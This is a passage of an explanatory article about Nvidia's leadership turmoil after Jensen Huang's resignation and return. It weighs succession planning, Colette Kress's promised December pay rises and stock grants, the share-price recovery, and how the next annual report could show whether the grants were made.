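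The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warned that companies that concentrate power in a founder are vulnerable when that person leaves suddenly. It said a systematic succession plan is also essential for national security, inews24 reported. Huang has a point that naming an heir years in advance can cause rivalry and lock in the wrong person, but a board can keep a confidential list of candidates and an emergency plan without naming one. Either might have spared employees some of the uncertainty of November.

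### Kress's job and the December rises

Kress went back to being only chief financial officer, and Jones stayed on as chair. In its announcement, Nvidia thanked Kress for her service and referred to her "continuing responsibilities" in finance. Nolan listed Kress's future among the questions raised by Huang's return, but there has been no sign that Huang wanted her to leave, and he praised her in front of the whole company.

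As of 5 December 2026, Nvidia does not appear to have publicly confirmed, changed, withdrawn or paid the early rises and grants she promised. Neither TechSpot nor inews24 mentioned pay in its account of Huang's meeting. Reporters would probably have headlined a cancellation, so their silence is some evidence that he didn't cancel the offer there. It is weaker evidence on whether he confirmed it, because reporters could easily have left out a brief assurance that the plan still stood.

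The lack of news by 5 December is also unsurprising. Kress had promised the money and shares for December, and most of the month remained. Companies normally tell employees about their pay rises privately, so some might already know their new salaries without any outlet having reported them.

Huang had good reasons to keep Kress's promise. She had made it to the entire workforce only six days before his own all-hands meeting, and she still ran the company's finances. Breaking the promise would have angered people just as he was asking them to forgive him.

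But the business case for a large offer had weakened. Kress had made the promise to keep people through a change of leadership, and that change was over. Many of the employees most likely to leave had wanted Huang back, and he had returned. According to a TechSpot headline, one engineer who had quit over Huang's departure, presumably Dai, admitted that he "may have moved too quickly". Nvidia's shares had also recovered about three fifths of what they lost after the resignation, even after falling on Tuesday, when other AI companies' shares also dropped sharply. At $155.38, they were still about 11% below their price just before the resignation and roughly 35% below the October peak.

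The recovery in the share price would also have reduced the number of shares in any grant that Nvidia fixed in dollars. A $60,000 grant would have come to about 476 shares at the price on 20 November, but only about 386 at the price on 24 November.

Huang's return may also have changed which employees the offer could help keep. His admirers had less reason to leave, while colleagues who called his return the worst outcome had more. Extra equity might do more to keep those colleagues than it would have done to keep engineers who expected Nvidia to decline without him. Someone can dislike working for Huang but still expect the shares to do well under him, and so be reluctant to forfeit unvested stock. Equity wouldn't do much to keep an employee who felt unsafe or badly treated.

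Nvidia's annual report, due in early 2027, should help outsiders judge whether the company made the additional grants. It will show how many awards Nvidia granted in the year to 31 January 2027, and subtracting the 49 million from the first half will give the total for the second. An unusually large second-half total would suggest that Kress's December grants went ahead, though the report may not separate them from awards to new employees.
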